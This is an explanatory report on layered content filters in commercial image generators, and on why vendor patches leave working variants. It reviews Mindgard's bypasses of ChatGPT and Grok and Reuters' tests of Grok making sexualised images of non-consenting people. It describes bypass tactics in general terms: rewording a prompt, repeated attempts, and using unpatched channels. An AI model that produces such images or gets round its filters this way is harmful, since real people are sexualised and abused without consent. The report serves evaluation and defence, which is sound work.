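# Layered content filters in commercial image generators: why fixes leave working variants, and what the filters can guarantee

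## How commercial image generators screen requests and pictures

A commercial image generator is an online service that makes pictures from written descriptions and, in most cases, edits photographs that users upload. OpenAI's ChatGPT Images, Google's Gemini and Imagen models, and Grok Imagine from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) are among the best known. The companies that run these services forbid some kinds of picture, above all sexual images of children, and enforce their rules with a series of automatic checks. The *safety stack* is the full set of filters and refusals that a request and its picture must pass before the user sees the picture.

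People find ways past these checks. When someone reports one, the company usually changes a filter or retrains a model. Several times in 2026, researchers found that a slightly altered request still worked after a company had announced a fix. This happens partly because each check works from different information and has to let many harmless requests through.

### From words to a picture

The service first converts the user's text into numbers that represent its meaning and passes them to an image model. A diffusion model, the type behind OpenAI's DALL·E series, starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture matching the text remains. An autoregressive model builds the picture piece by piece, basing each new piece on the text and the pieces so far. OpenAI moved to the autoregressive design in March 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025); a system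 card is a developer's account of a model's risks and safeguards. If the user uploads a photograph, the model also uses it as input and returns an altered version.

The model fills in many details that the user never mentioned. Someone who asks for "a doctor" gets a face, a room and a time of day. A filter that checks the words is therefore checking an incomplete description of the picture.

### One request, stage by stage

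In 2025 OpenAI generally allowed violence in artistic, creative or fictional contexts and tried to prevent photorealistic, graphically violent pictures in certain contexts. A legitimate request can come close to what OpenAI tried to prevent. For example, a journalist who writes about road safety might ask ChatGPT for a press photograph of a two-car crash at a rural junction, with paramedics beside a covered stretcher. The request is for a photorealistic picture, and its subject is injury.

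The chat model reads the request first and can decline to start the image tool. It can use the earlier conversation as context, which may help the journalist if she has already explained her article. It has no picture to inspect and cannot confirm that the article exists. Its refusals come from training, and its answers can vary between runs, so it may refuse a request and accept the same one a minute later.

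The next check is the *prompt filter*, which examines the user's text and any uploaded picture before the service makes an image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes safety classifiers that evaluate the request before it goes to the image model. A classifier is a model that assigns its input to a category, usually by computing a score. Here the input includes the words "crash" and "stretcher". The image doesn't exist yet, so the filter can only predict whether the image model will draw a clean blanket or a pool of blood.

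Suppose the journalist instead uploads her own photograph of the junction and asks the generator to add the crash. In March 2025 OpenAI compared every upload with known child abuse material, using a tool from the child-safety organisation Thorn. It also ran a classifier that sorted uploads into "no photorealistic person", "photorealistic adult" and "photorealistic child". At that launch it allowed no edits to realistic photographs of children, so it would have refused the request if the photograph showed a schoolboy at the kerb, whatever the text said.

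Checking only the photograph misses some requests that are objectionable because of how the picture and prompt combine. A portrait of a neighbour and a request to add a stretcher to a street scene are each harmless, but a request to put this neighbour on the stretcher may not be. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the successor model, describes an added check that analyses uploaded pictures and prompts together to catch malicious edits. This check cannot establish whether the neighbour agreed. More source pictures also mean more combinations to assess, and xAI's developer guide, *Model Capabilities*, describes edits that combine up to five.

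If the request gets this far, the generator itself may change it. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a "thinking mode" that reasons about a request before drawing, and OpenAI trained it to turn a request for a forbidden picture into a safe one. The journalist might receive a picture of a wrecked car and an ambulance, with no stretcher. Later filters then have less to catch, since thinking mode produced forbidden pictures much less often than the ordinary mode in OpenAI's own tests. But changing requests also makes errors harder to notice. Users can tell when a request has been refused, but they may think a milder picture than they asked for is just the model's style, and the change won't appear in a count of blocked requests.

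The *output filter* checks the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI uses what it calls a safety reasoning model, which compares both text and images with the company's content policies. If the image model drew a pool of blood, the output filter can check for it in the image, while the prompt filter had only the prompt to check. But a picture usually contains little evidence of its purpose. An illustration for a road-safety article can be identical to a picture made to frighten the relatives of a crash victim. The Images 2.5 card describes a monitor that OpenAI trained to reason about the intent of the prompt as well, which helps when the prompt reveals that intent.

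Some review happens afterwards. OpenAI gives the most detail about biological risks, for which it combines automated systems with human reviewers and suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse. This kind of review can use an account's history, which the earlier checks lack. Two hundred requests in an hour, each reworded slightly after a block, suggest misuse more strongly than a single crash picture does. But later review cannot recall a picture that the user has already saved.

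### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Many of these filters compute a score, and the company or a customer decides which scores lead to a block. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes this most explicitly, for Google's text models. The filter gives each response a score between 0 and 1 for the probability that it belongs to a category of harm, and another for severity. It sorts both scores into four levels (negligible, low, medium, high), and the customer chooses the level at which blocking starts, called the *threshold*. In one of Google's sample outputs, the filter blocked a response that scored about 0.72 for harassment, a medium level, because the sample used the strictest setting. The same response would have passed at the most lenient setting.

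A crash scene can get a high probability score and a low severity score, because it almost certainly contains harm but may depict it mildly. Google's default method blocks an item when either score reaches the chosen level, so an item with a high probability score is blocked even if its severity is low.

Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes three thresholds that Imagen customers can choose for filtering pictures. The middle one is the default. Google warns that the most lenient, which blocks fewer requests, may increase objectionable content.

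Two rates describe what a threshold does. *Recall* is the share of forbidden images or requests that a filter catches. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive, of which 20 are forbidden and 980 harmless, and the journalist's request scores 0.6 on the filter's scale. With invented but plausible numbers, two thresholds might compare like this:

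| Filter blocks scores of | Forbidden requests blocked | Recall | Harmless requests blocked | False positive rate | The crash picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and above | 14 of 20 | 70% | 10 of 980 | about 1% | passes |
| 0.5 and above | 18 of 20 | 90% | 49 of 980 | 5% | blocked |

The lower threshold blocks four more forbidden requests but also 39 more harmless ones. Of the 67 requests it blocks, 49 are harmless. The false positive rate is only 5%, but harmless requests far outnumber forbidden ones.

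OpenAI made this kind of choice with its 2025 classifier for photographs of people, which it tuned to label ambiguous cases as "child". On a test set with 1,113 realistic pictures of children, recall was 97%, so the classifier missed about 33. Precision, the share of "child" labels that were correct, was 80%, so roughly 270 other pictures were wrongly labeled "child". Most people would accept that trade-off for child safety, but the right balance is less obvious for pictures of road accidents.

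Recall also depends on a *judge*, the person or model that decides whether a test image breaks the rules. For Images 2.0, OpenAI used a grading model and took the consensus of ten judgements per image. If the judge and the filter both miss the same kind of prohibited picture, the recall figure leaves out those misses.

Several filters in a row are best judged by the recall of the whole stack, meaning the share of forbidden images that at least one filter catches. If a prompt filter and an output filter each catch 80%, only 4% of forbidden images escape both when their misses are unrelated (0.2 × 0.2), but 20% escape when they miss exactly the same images, which makes one filter redundant. Real stacks presumably fall somewhere between, because filters that one company builds around one policy, perhaps with overlapping training data, are likely to miss some of the same images. OpenAI's card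 for Images 2.0 gives evidence of this overlap by reporting how many forbidden images the prompt layer caught that the image layer had missed.

### What Google and SpaceXAI publish

Google screens Gemini images in a similar way. According to Google Cloud, the model may refuse, a filter may block the prompt, or a filter may block the finished image. Google's published error codes show which categories it checks at each stage. It checks both prompts and images for violence, hate, sexual content, children and celebrities. The codes for "dangerous content", "toxic" and "vulgar" apply only to prompts, and one for faces applies only to images. So if an innocently worded prompt produces a picture with dangerous content, no filter of that name checks the picture, though the broader image codes for "prohibited content" and "other" may cover it.

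Refusals are harder to count than blocks. When the Gemini model itself refuses a request, the response carries the code STOP, which Google's documentation for its text models lists as the code for an ordinary finish. A developer who counted only the safety codes would miss these refusals.

Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* describes scores for prompts and pictures on attributes that include "Violence" and "Death, Harm & Tragedy". The journalist could see how her prompt scored on both, but she could not tell from the scores why a filter blocked it, because Google does not filter on every attribute it reports and withholds the scores of some sensitive internal filters. The error message for a blocked prompt includes the advice "Try rephrasing the prompt." This is sensible advice for her, but it also describes what an *adaptive tester* does, which is to see what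 was blocked and change the next attempt accordingly.

Google's model cards are much less specific. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) lists "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering" but gives no recall for the filters. Outsiders can learn a fair amount about how Google's filters are set up, but little about how often they miss. By contrast, OpenAI's image system cards give detection rates but no thresholds.

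SpaceXAI does not appear to have published a stage-by-stage account of Grok's image filters. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) covers risks such as weapons of mass destruction. It also describes how the company monitors public interaction with Grok on X and responds to problems as they appear, which is closer to later review than to a filter. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) notes that Grok's terms of service include a warning that output may be sexual or violent depending on the prompt. Edser's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* reports that SpaceX named Grok's looser "spicy" mode as a business risk in its share-offering papers. Because Grok is permissive on purpose, it is harder to establish that a given picture is a failure of the filters.

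### From blocklists to reasoning monitors

OpenAI did not document the filters of its earlier generators in detail, so much of what outsiders know about them comes from reverse engineering. In *Exposing the Guardrails*, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) measured how long DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 took to reject requests. Rejection time can indicate which kind of filter acted, because comparing a prompt with a list of words takes almost no time, while a check on a finished picture can run only after the picture has been generated.

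Villa and colleagues tested DALL·E 2 with 25 words and names that it always rejected, then with altered spellings of them. It rejected every original within a quarter of a second. It also rejected the altered versions, but more slowly and after less regular delays. This suggests a *blocklist*, a list of forbidden words, with a slower filter behind it. Villa and colleagues suggest that the slower filter compared the prompt's meaning with sensitive concepts, but say this is a guess.

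DALL·E 3 placed a language model in front of the image model to rewrite each prompt in more detail. The language model also acted as a filter, since it could refuse a prompt outright and often toned prompts down. Villa and colleagues scored prompts before and after rewriting with OpenAI's public moderation tool, and among 33 English prompts that DALL·E 3 accepted, the median harm score fell by 84%. The scores cover only the text, so they don't measure how much milder the pictures were.

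The timings also suggested an image filter. Across 3,329 requests to DALL·E 3, most rejections came within five seconds, but a small cluster came at around 12.5 seconds, just after a successful picture would usually arrive. ChatGPT also leaked the rewritten prompt to the user's browser, though the page never displayed it, so the researchers could time the rewriting and the drawing separately. One type of error message always arrived early, and another arrived only after the picture should have been finished. The researchers collected only 40 error messages this way, but the pattern agrees with the larger set. They reported the leak, and OpenAI acknowledged it.

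An upgraded image generator can accept requests that its predecessor rejected. Of 84 test prompts, DALL·E 3 rejected 11 that DALL·E 2 accepted, and it accepted 8 that DALL·E 2 rejected. Chance may account for some of the eight, since DALL·E 3 sometimes accepted a prompt on one attempt and rejected it on another. Stronger evidence comes from a set of 100 rewritten prompts from which DALL·E 3 had already made pictures, 23 of which DALL·E 2 rejected.

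In March 2025, OpenAI introduced a multimodal reasoning monitor to check finished images from GPT-4o's image tool. The monitor is a model that takes in both text and pictures, and OpenAI trained it specifically to reason about the company's policies. For DALL·E, OpenAI had tried to prevent any picture of a public figure. The 2025 rules allowed pictures of adult public figures but prohibited, for example, erotic or hateful ones. A list of names can enforce the older rule reasonably well, but it can't tell which pictures of a person the newer rules allow. By April 2026 the monitor covered inputs as well as outputs. According to OpenAI's card for Images 2.5, policy checks by a language model replace the text classifiers at the front of the system.

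A reasoning monitor can treat a crash in a news picture differently from a crash in a threat, which a blocklist cannot do. But it is somewhat less predictable, because a company can read its entire blocklist but cannot list in advance what a reasoning monitor will let through.

### Patches, variants and residual bypasses

A *patch* is a change a vendor makes to the safety stack or the model in response to a reported failure. A *variant* is a changed version of a reported prompt, meant to produce the same forbidden result. A *residual bypass* is a variant that still produces a forbidden image after the patch.

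Imagine a vendor that forbids pictures of teapots. Someone reports that "a china vessel with a spout, ready to pour" produces a teapot, and the vendor blocks that sentence. This is a *per-pattern patch*: it targets one reported prompt or family of wordings, and leaves alone the kind of image the prompt produced. Another user asks for the centrepiece of a Victorian tea table. That is a variant, and if a teapot appears, it is a residual bypass. The vendor had other options, because every stage of the stack is a place for a patch:

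| Place in the stack | Possible patch after the teapot report |
|---|---|
| Chat model | New instructions or training examples, so that it declines requests for spouted vessels |
| Prompt filter, text | The reported sentence on a blocklist, a retrained classifier, or a lower threshold |
| Prompt filter, uploads | A check for tea sets in uploaded photographs |
| Generator | Further training, so that it draws a mug instead |
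| Output filter | A classifier with better recall for teapots, or a lower threshold |
| Accounts and access | A suspended account, or a tool open to fewer users |

A change to the text filter acts on descriptions of teapots, which users can word in many ways. Changing the output filter instead affects pictures of teapots, whatever the wording of the prompt, but it also blocks some pictures of watering cans. Experiments are needed to find out how far each type of patch reaches beyond the reported prompt.

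In response to the outcry over sexualised Grok images in January 2026, SpaceXAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, while the separate Grok app still made pictures for people without a subscription, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Later that month, X announced that the Grok account there would no longer generate images of real people in revealing clothing, as Molla reported in *X says it’s stopping Grok from putting real people in bikinis*. Both changes applied to a channel through which people reach the model, and a patch to one channel does not necessarily affect the others.

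Google Cloud does not update the configurable filters of text models it has already released, and saves changes for future versions. A customer who stays on an old version therefore keeps any failure in those filters, unless Google addresses it elsewhere in the stack.

A single refusal after a patch is weak evidence that the patch works. DALL·E 3 sometimes rejected a prompt and accepted the identical prompt on another attempt, and any stack that includes a language model may do the same. If a tester sends the reported prompt once and gets a refusal, the same prompt may still succeed on a later attempt, and variants of it remain untested.

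## Case reports of fixes followed by working variants

Twice in 2026, a British security company, Mindgard, told OpenAI that ChatGPT would make pictures that OpenAI forbids. Both times, OpenAI said it had acted, and Mindgard then made another forbidden picture and took it to the BBC. In July, Mindgard said that one of its two methods also worked on Grok. Accounts like these are case reports, which describe a particular failure, usually with a few pictures as proof, but don't measure how often it happens.

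The order of events matters a good deal, because a variant counts as a residual bypass only if it works after the patch.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 December 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT Image 1.5 to all ChatGPT users |
| 1 January 2026 | Mindgard finds a way to make sexualised images of real people with ChatGPT |
| 28 January | Mindgard reports it to OpenAI |
| 19 February | Mindgard publishes the finding |
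| 21 April | OpenAI releases ChatGPT Images 2.0 |
| May | Mindgard tests altered versions of a popular joke prompt, reports the results to OpenAI and gets an automated reply |
| 11–12 June | Mindgard finds that the prompt works on Grok, reports it to SpaceXAI and gets an automated reply |
| 18 June | The BBC reports both ChatGPT cases, OpenAI's new safeguards, and methods that still work |
| 14 July | Mindgard publishes the Grok finding and says it is still waiting for a satisfactory fix to ChatGPT |
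| 8 September | OpenAI releases ChatGPT Images 2.5 |

### Sexualised images of real people

Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) reports that a user could get past ChatGPT's safeguards and generate images of real or invented people in sexualised positions. Mindgard told OpenAI almost four weeks after finding the bypass and published the report three weeks later.

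OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but in June Mindgard's researchers told the BBC that an alternative approach still worked and showed it a new picture made that way. Capital FM reproduces the BBC's article in *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*.

"Alternative approach" could mean, for example, a reworded request or a different method. In the teapot example, Mindgard might have described the same china vessel in new words, or uploaded a photograph of a tea set with an instruction to edit it. OpenAI's patch was narrow if Mindgard only reworded its request, but it may have completely blocked the original method if Mindgard switched to another. In either case, the output filter let through a sexualised picture of a real person.

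### A joke prompt with a word or two changed

The second case began with a prompt that many people were sharing because it produced funny or uncanny pictures. Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* describes how the company tested the prompt in early May and found that changing a word or two was enough to produce scenes of torture and sexual abuse. The BBC saw some of the pictures, including one of a man with a large head injury, one of a dead young woman covered in blood, and one of a frightened young woman, tied up and gagged. Others showed nudity. All the people pictured were adults, and none were real.

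The prompt did not specify what the picture should show. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder and a professor of computing at Lancaster University, told the BBC that ChatGPT chose such subjects of "its own volition", and called the instruction "perfectly innocent-looking". The phrase "its own volition" makes an ordinary process sound stranger than it is, because an image model always fills in what the user leaves out, and this user had left out almost everything. The particular details it filled in were surprising, however.

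The second remark slightly understates what was wrong with the prompt. According to Mindgard's own July account, the wording left the subject open but was also meant to get the model to set its rules aside. OpenAI's policies prohibit attempts to bypass its safeguards, so the prompt did contain something for a filter to detect, though it wasn't a word for blood or nudity.

The text contained no forbidden subject, so blocking the pictures depended mostly on the output filter. If that filter was running as OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes, it passed each of the pictures that Mindgard showed the BBC. ChatGPT also gave the pictures titles, including "Grim crime scene aftermath" and "abandoned in fear and restraint". So some part of the system produced a fairly accurate description of the scene, though perhaps too late for any filter to use.

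OpenAI's published rules for ChatGPT's behaviour prohibit erotica and extreme gore, with exceptions for news, art, science and similar contexts, but nobody supplied such a context for these pictures. Mindgard's reading of one picture as showing signs of sexual violence is an interpretation. However, OpenAI responded to the BBC's enquiry by trying to stop pictures of this type, which comes close to agreeing that they broke the rules.

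OpenAI may have made two fixes. The researchers believe, based on how ChatGPT behaved, that OpenAI tried to block the prompt at some point after their report in May, and that they easily got around the block. OpenAI announced the second fix after the BBC contacted it, but the researchers said that further small changes to the prompt still produced disturbing pictures.

The best evidence that a variant worked after OpenAI said it had addressed the prompt is a photo caption in another copy of the BBC's article, Graphic Online's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. The caption says that Mindgard made the redacted picture after OpenAI's statement. Without that detail, the researchers could have collected all their working variants beforehand. But OpenAI was still rolling out protections in June, so Mindgard might have made the picture before they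 were all in place.

Mindgard said in a July post that a follow-up audit found the same behaviour with only minor changes to the prompt. The post gives no date for the audit, which may be the work the BBC had already reported rather than a second confirmation four weeks later.

### Which image model drew the pictures

The BBC named the model as GPT-5.4, which is the chat model. When OpenAI released GPT Image 1.5, it said in *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025) that the image model worked with whichever chat model the user had selected. So the name GPT-5.4 does not show which image model generated the pictures.

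The pictures from May and June almost certainly came from Images 2.0. OpenAI released that model on 21 April 2026, and eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* reports that its standard mode was available to ChatGPT users from the first day. Its successor arrived in September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). It is unclear which mode the researchers used, and this could matter because thinking mode produced forbidden pictures less often in OpenAI's tests.

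In January the default image model was GPT Image 1.5, then sixteen days old. OpenAI still offered the previous version as a separate option in ChatGPT, so it is slightly less certain which model was used.

The first case is weaker evidence about patches because Mindgard found the original problem on one image model and showed the BBC its alternative approach after OpenAI had moved to another. OpenAI describes the safety stack of Images 2.0 as built on the same foundations as version 1.5's, so a change to a filter could have carried over, but anything OpenAI had trained into the old image model might not have. A patch that worked in March could therefore have stopped working in April without anyone finding a way around it. The second case doesn't have this problem, because the report, the patch and the new variants all came while Images 2.0 was the current model.

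OpenAI has since changed its filters. Images 2.5 checks uploaded pictures and prompts together, which is relevant to the first case. It also replaces text classifiers with policy checks by a language model. This change is more relevant to the second case, because a language model might recognise an attempt to persuade a model to ignore its rules even when the prompt names no forbidden subject. OpenAI does not connect either change with Mindgard's reports. Its *Deployment safety* page also lists a system card for a later version, Images 2.6, so OpenAI has updated the product at least twice since the June findings.

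### What OpenAI said and what Mindgard guessed

OpenAI said of the joke prompt in a statement to the BBC, "After investigating this trend, we've introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt." The company also said it has several layers of protection meant to stop forbidden pictures from reaching users, combines automated systems with human review, and tries to block forbidden uploads. The BBC understood that OpenAI was still monitoring the problem and adding protections to discourage the model from making pictures in response to the prompt.

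OpenAI said it had added safeguards against "this type of prompt", but it did not claim that they would stop every variant. Its April system card had already reported that some forbidden pictures got past every layer in its own tests. However, "this type of prompt" surely covers more than one exact wording, and the researchers say that small changes were enough to get past whatever OpenAI had added.

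Mindgard offered an explanation in July. The persistence of the behaviour "would seem to indicate" that OpenAI had added "a pretty simple classifier" and left the model's underlying tendency alone. The company was looking at ChatGPT from outside, and this is a guess. It fits the observations, but so do several other explanations:

- OpenAI gave the chat model new instructions or training, which made it refuse the prompt more often but not always.
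- It added a sophisticated classifier and set a high threshold, to avoid blocking harmless versions of the joke.
- It was partway through introducing a larger set of changes.

The BBC's information about encouraging the model not to respond suggests, if anything, a change to the chat model's refusals rather than a new classifier, although OpenAI could have made both changes.

The harmless original also made the patch harder to design. People were sharing the joke prompt because it usually produced an amusing picture, and the forbidden version differed by only a word or two. A prompt filter broad enough to stop every variant would probably have refused many people who only wanted the joke. A change to the output filter would have avoided some of those refusals, since an amusing picture looks nothing like a picture of a gagged woman. Mindgard's complaint that OpenAI should have dealt with the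 model's tendency suggests a third option, training the generator further, which presumably takes longer than adding a filter.

Outsiders could partly test the classifier guess. They could time the refusals, as Villa and colleagues did with DALL·E, which might show whether ChatGPT was now stopping the joke prompt before it drew anything. They could also send harmless prompts with similar wording. If ChatGPT refused those too, the patch would be reacting to the words. Mindgard's July post reports neither test.

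Mindgard sells this kind of testing. In its post, it invites companies about to launch an AI product to get in touch, and it lists among its conclusions that organisations need independent testers. This is little reason to doubt the pictures, since the BBC saw some of them and how the researchers had prompted ChatGPT, but it is a reason to be careful with the interpretation. A company in this business gains from publishing its successes, has little reason to publish its failed attempts, and may be drawn to phrases such as "skeleton key", Mindgard's term for the prompt.

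Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in evaluating AI models who was not involved in Mindgard's research, told the BBC that the companies' task was "mountainous" and described it as a game of cat and mouse, in which better protections lead to more sophisticated ways around them. Her description fits the general history of filters better than it fits this case, where the workaround was only to change a word or two.

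Neither vendor seems to have handled the reports well at first. Mindgard says OpenAI sent only an automated reply to its report in May, and SpaceXAI did the same in June. OpenAI took further action after the BBC got in touch. The timing suggests that the BBC's enquiry helped, but OpenAI's statement mentions a "trend", so the company may have been looking into the viral prompt anyway. The person who found the failure probably has the best list of variants to test, and a vendor that never contacts them misses the chance to have them retest before it announces a patch.

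### The same prompt on Grok

Mindgard published 32 days after its report to SpaceXAI, giving Axios the story first. Researchers had used the joke prompt and its variants to get pictures of nude women and bloody body parts from Grok. SpaceXAI did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

Nobody announced a patch for this prompt on Grok, so the Grok finding can't count as a residual bypass. It does show that the failure was not peculiar to OpenAI, since a prompt people had developed on OpenAI's product also got past Grok's safety stack. Mindgard says the prompt works on a variety of other models too, but Grok is the only one the post discusses in detail. A plausible reason the prompt works across products is that any prompt filter that looks for forbidden subjects will struggle with a request that names none.

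Axios also tried the prompt, and Grok refused every time. Mindgard had a video of the prompt working the weekend before publication, and told Axios that repeated attempts can eventually produce a forbidden picture.

Mindgard's explanation may well be right. A prompt that works once in twenty attempts has about a three-in-four chance of failing five times in a row. But SpaceXAI, which had had the report for a month, could also have changed something between the weekend and Axios's test. Or Mindgard and Axios may have used different accounts or different versions of Grok, which SpaceXAI had restricted unevenly since January. Mindgard's explanation is also hard to refute unless it says roughly how many attempts it needed, because however many times a journalist is refused, the next attempt might work.

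Mindgard was struck that ChatGPT's pictures resembled crime-scene photographs, while Grok's were closer to horror films and studio photography. Garraghan suggested that the two models may have learned from different material, and Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the ChatGPT problem, also believes that ChatGPT's pictures reflect its training data. Training data must play some part, but OpenAI designed Images 2.0 for greater realism in general, which could account for much of the photographic look. The filters also affect the comparison, because the researchers saw only pictures that had passed them. If Grok's output filter caught realistic gore more reliably than stylised gore, the pictures that passed would look stylised whatever the model had learned.

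Garraghan also told Axios that the technique could be adapted to make deepfakes of real people, and that more testing would turn up much worse material. These are predictions, though they may be right. The deepfake that Mindgard showed the BBC was made with ChatGPT, using a different method.

### From one picture to a rate

If a company says that its product no longer makes a certain kind of image, one such image made afterwards is enough to prove that a bypass remains. The ChatGPT joke prompt case meets this standard reasonably well, because the vendor confirmed a patch and the picture was made after it.

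Case reports show that forbidden images can get through the filters, but it is much harder to estimate from them how common such images are. By September 2026 people were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's image models. If one in a million were forbidden and got through, that would be about 3,000 a week, while one in a thousand would be about 3 million. A few redacted pictures in a news article are consistent with either rate.

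The reports also don't include the number of attempts the pictures took. The researchers' descriptions ("easily circumvented", "only minor variation") suggest it took few. But they are specialists who had been working with this prompt for weeks, and it may be harder for someone who saw the joke on social media. The BBC sensibly withheld the prompt, so readers cannot check how easy it is.

The missing attempt counts are the biggest gap in the evidence for judging a patch. If 60 of every 100 variants produced a forbidden picture before OpenAI's patch and 2 did afterwards, the patch would have removed almost all of the problem, but Mindgard could still truthfully report that small changes to the prompt worked. It could report the same if the number had fallen only to 55.

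Patches that fail also get more publicity than patches that hold. In an earlier case, Microsoft added safeguards to its image generator, Designer, after AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift spread on X in January 2024. Michigan Public (2024) mentions this change in one sentence and credits it to the technology publication 404 Media. The sentence does not identify the safeguards or describe anyone testing variants afterwards. The patch may have held, or people may have found a way around it within a day. Counting the published cases would therefore give a poor estimate of how often patches fail, even if every case were accurate.

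## Tests of products in use by journalists, researchers and regulators

Unlike Mindgard, the reporters who tested Grok in January 2026 published a count of their attempts. They started on 14 January, the day X announced that the Grok account on its platform would no longer put real people in revealing clothing, and ran a second round about two weeks later.

### Nine reporters and 98 prompts

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, published on 3 February, describes a test of the Grok chatbot by nine of the news agency's journalists. According to a longer copy of the article, the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, six men and three women in the United States and Britain uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked Grok to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and told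 it that the pictures belonged to friends, colleagues or strangers who had not agreed to this.

In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In the second, on 27 and 28 January, it did so for 29 of 43 (67%). The reporters never asked for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the figures don't cover those.

The example prompts in the article use no trick. They make clear that the person had not agreed, so a chat model or prompt filter had all the information it needed to refuse. Some reporters added that the person was shy or had suffered abuse. Of the 45 first-round successes, 31 came after a warning that the person was particularly vulnerable, and 17 after the reporter had said that the images would be used to degrade them. The article does not report how many of the ten unsuccessful prompts contained similar warnings, so we cannot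 tell whether the warnings made Grok less likely to produce the images.

Grok failed to produce a sexualised image 24 times over the two rounds, but it called the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In others it gave no answer, returned a generic error message, or drew a different person who seemed to be invented. A safety measure may have caused the substitution, much as OpenAI trained its thinking mode to draw milder pictures. The error messages might have come from a filter or from an overloaded server. If some were server faults, Grok's safeguards stopped fewer than 24 requests.

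The reporters also sent identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined to produce any images. So other companies could already stop requests this blunt. Their filters might not stop a more determined user, since Mindgard had found a way to make sexualised images of real people with ChatGPT two weeks earlier. The article gives no count of the prompts sent to each rival. Even if each had refused all 98, its true failure rate could still be about 3%.

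### Did Grok improve between the rounds?

Chance could plausibly account for the fall from 82% to 67%. Pooling the rounds gives 74 successes in 98 prompts, or 75.5%. With that rate and these sample sizes, the standard error of the difference is about 8.8 percentage points. The observed gap of 14.4 points is 1.64 standard errors, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.10 in a *two-proportion test*. This means that if Grok had not changed, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about one time in ten.

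Researchers conventionally want a p-value below 0.05, but the range of changes that fit the data is more informative. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 3. Reuters would have needed about 140 prompts in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall as large as the one it observed.

The evidence for an improvement is probably weaker still, because the calculation treats every prompt as an independent trial. At least one reporter followed a successful request with more extreme ones about the same colleague, and requests in a single conversation are likely to succeed or fail together. The prompts may also have differed between the rounds.

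The sample is large enough to show that the chatbot was still complying with at least half of requests like these two weeks after the announcement. On the same assumption, 29 successes in 43 attempts put the second-round rate between about 52% and 80%.

Reuters asked the companies for comment five days before the second round, and the European Commission announced an investigation the day before it. Lawyers for X and xAI later said that extra safeguards were in place by 20 January. The companies did not answer Reuters' questions about what they had changed, so even a clear improvement between the rounds would have been hard to attribute to a particular patch.

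### The public account and the other ways in

Reuters found that Grok's public account on X no longer produced the same flood of sexualised images, while the chatbot still made them on request. The two are different routes to the same generator. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes three offerings:

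- the @Grok account, which replies to people in threads on X, where the pictures are public by default;
- Grok on X, a chatbot inside the platform;
- standalone Grok, an app and a website.

Other people can see pictures from the chatbot or standalone Grok only if the user shares them. The chatbot, standalone Grok and the @Grok account all received the Grok Imagine model in July 2025. In December, X added an "Edit Image" button that sent users to the standalone website, so they could edit a photograph from X where the rules for the @Grok account did not apply.

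The teapot vendor might offer its generator through both a public forum and a private app. If it adds a teapot filter only to the forum's software, the app will still draw a teapot from the exact sentence that someone reported, so nobody needs a variant. The filter may work perfectly on the forum, and anyone who checks only the forum will think the problem is solved.

Researchers at AI Forensics, a European non-profit organisation, soon found that people could avoid the restrictions on X by going to Grok's website or using Grok Imagine directly, as Desmarais reported for Euronews in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. When Euronews tried one prompt itself on 20 January, Grok refused and said that users could no longer "reliably" make explicit images. That statement is poor evidence, because a chatbot can describe its safeguards wrongly.

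The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) records two further tests. The Guardian reported on 16 January that it had turned photographs of clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis, and had posted the results on X without any sign of moderation. On 9 March Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse, made a sexualised video from a photograph of a real man. Both tests involved video, and a filter designed for still pictures may work less well on video.

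| Date in 2026 | Tester | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | Reuters | Chatbot | 45 of 55 prompts succeeded |
| Reported 16 January | The Guardian | Video generation | Videos made and posted on X |
| 19 January | AI Forensics | Website and Grok Imagine | Both still open |
| 20 January | Euronews | Not stated | One prompt refused |
| 27–28 January | Reuters | Chatbot | 29 of 43 prompts succeeded |
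| 9 March | Offlimits | Grok, video generation | Video of a real man undressing |

The companies' lawyers told Offlimits that by 20 January the restrictions on revealing clothing covered the @Grok account, Grok on X and the chatbot on the website. The AI Forensics finding from the day before and the refusal that Euronews received are consistent with that claim. The second Reuters round is harder to reconcile with it, but the article does not say which version of the chatbot the reporters used, and the lawyers' list left out the standalone app. If the reporters used the app, their 29 successes may reflect another route that the restrictions did not cover, but if they used the website, the new safeguards were in place and failed most of the time.

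### Counting pictures instead of prompts

According to the Canadian privacy office, AI Forensics also analysed more than 20,000 images that people made with Grok between 25 December and 1 January, and over half contained people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January, the share in its sample had fallen to close to 10%.

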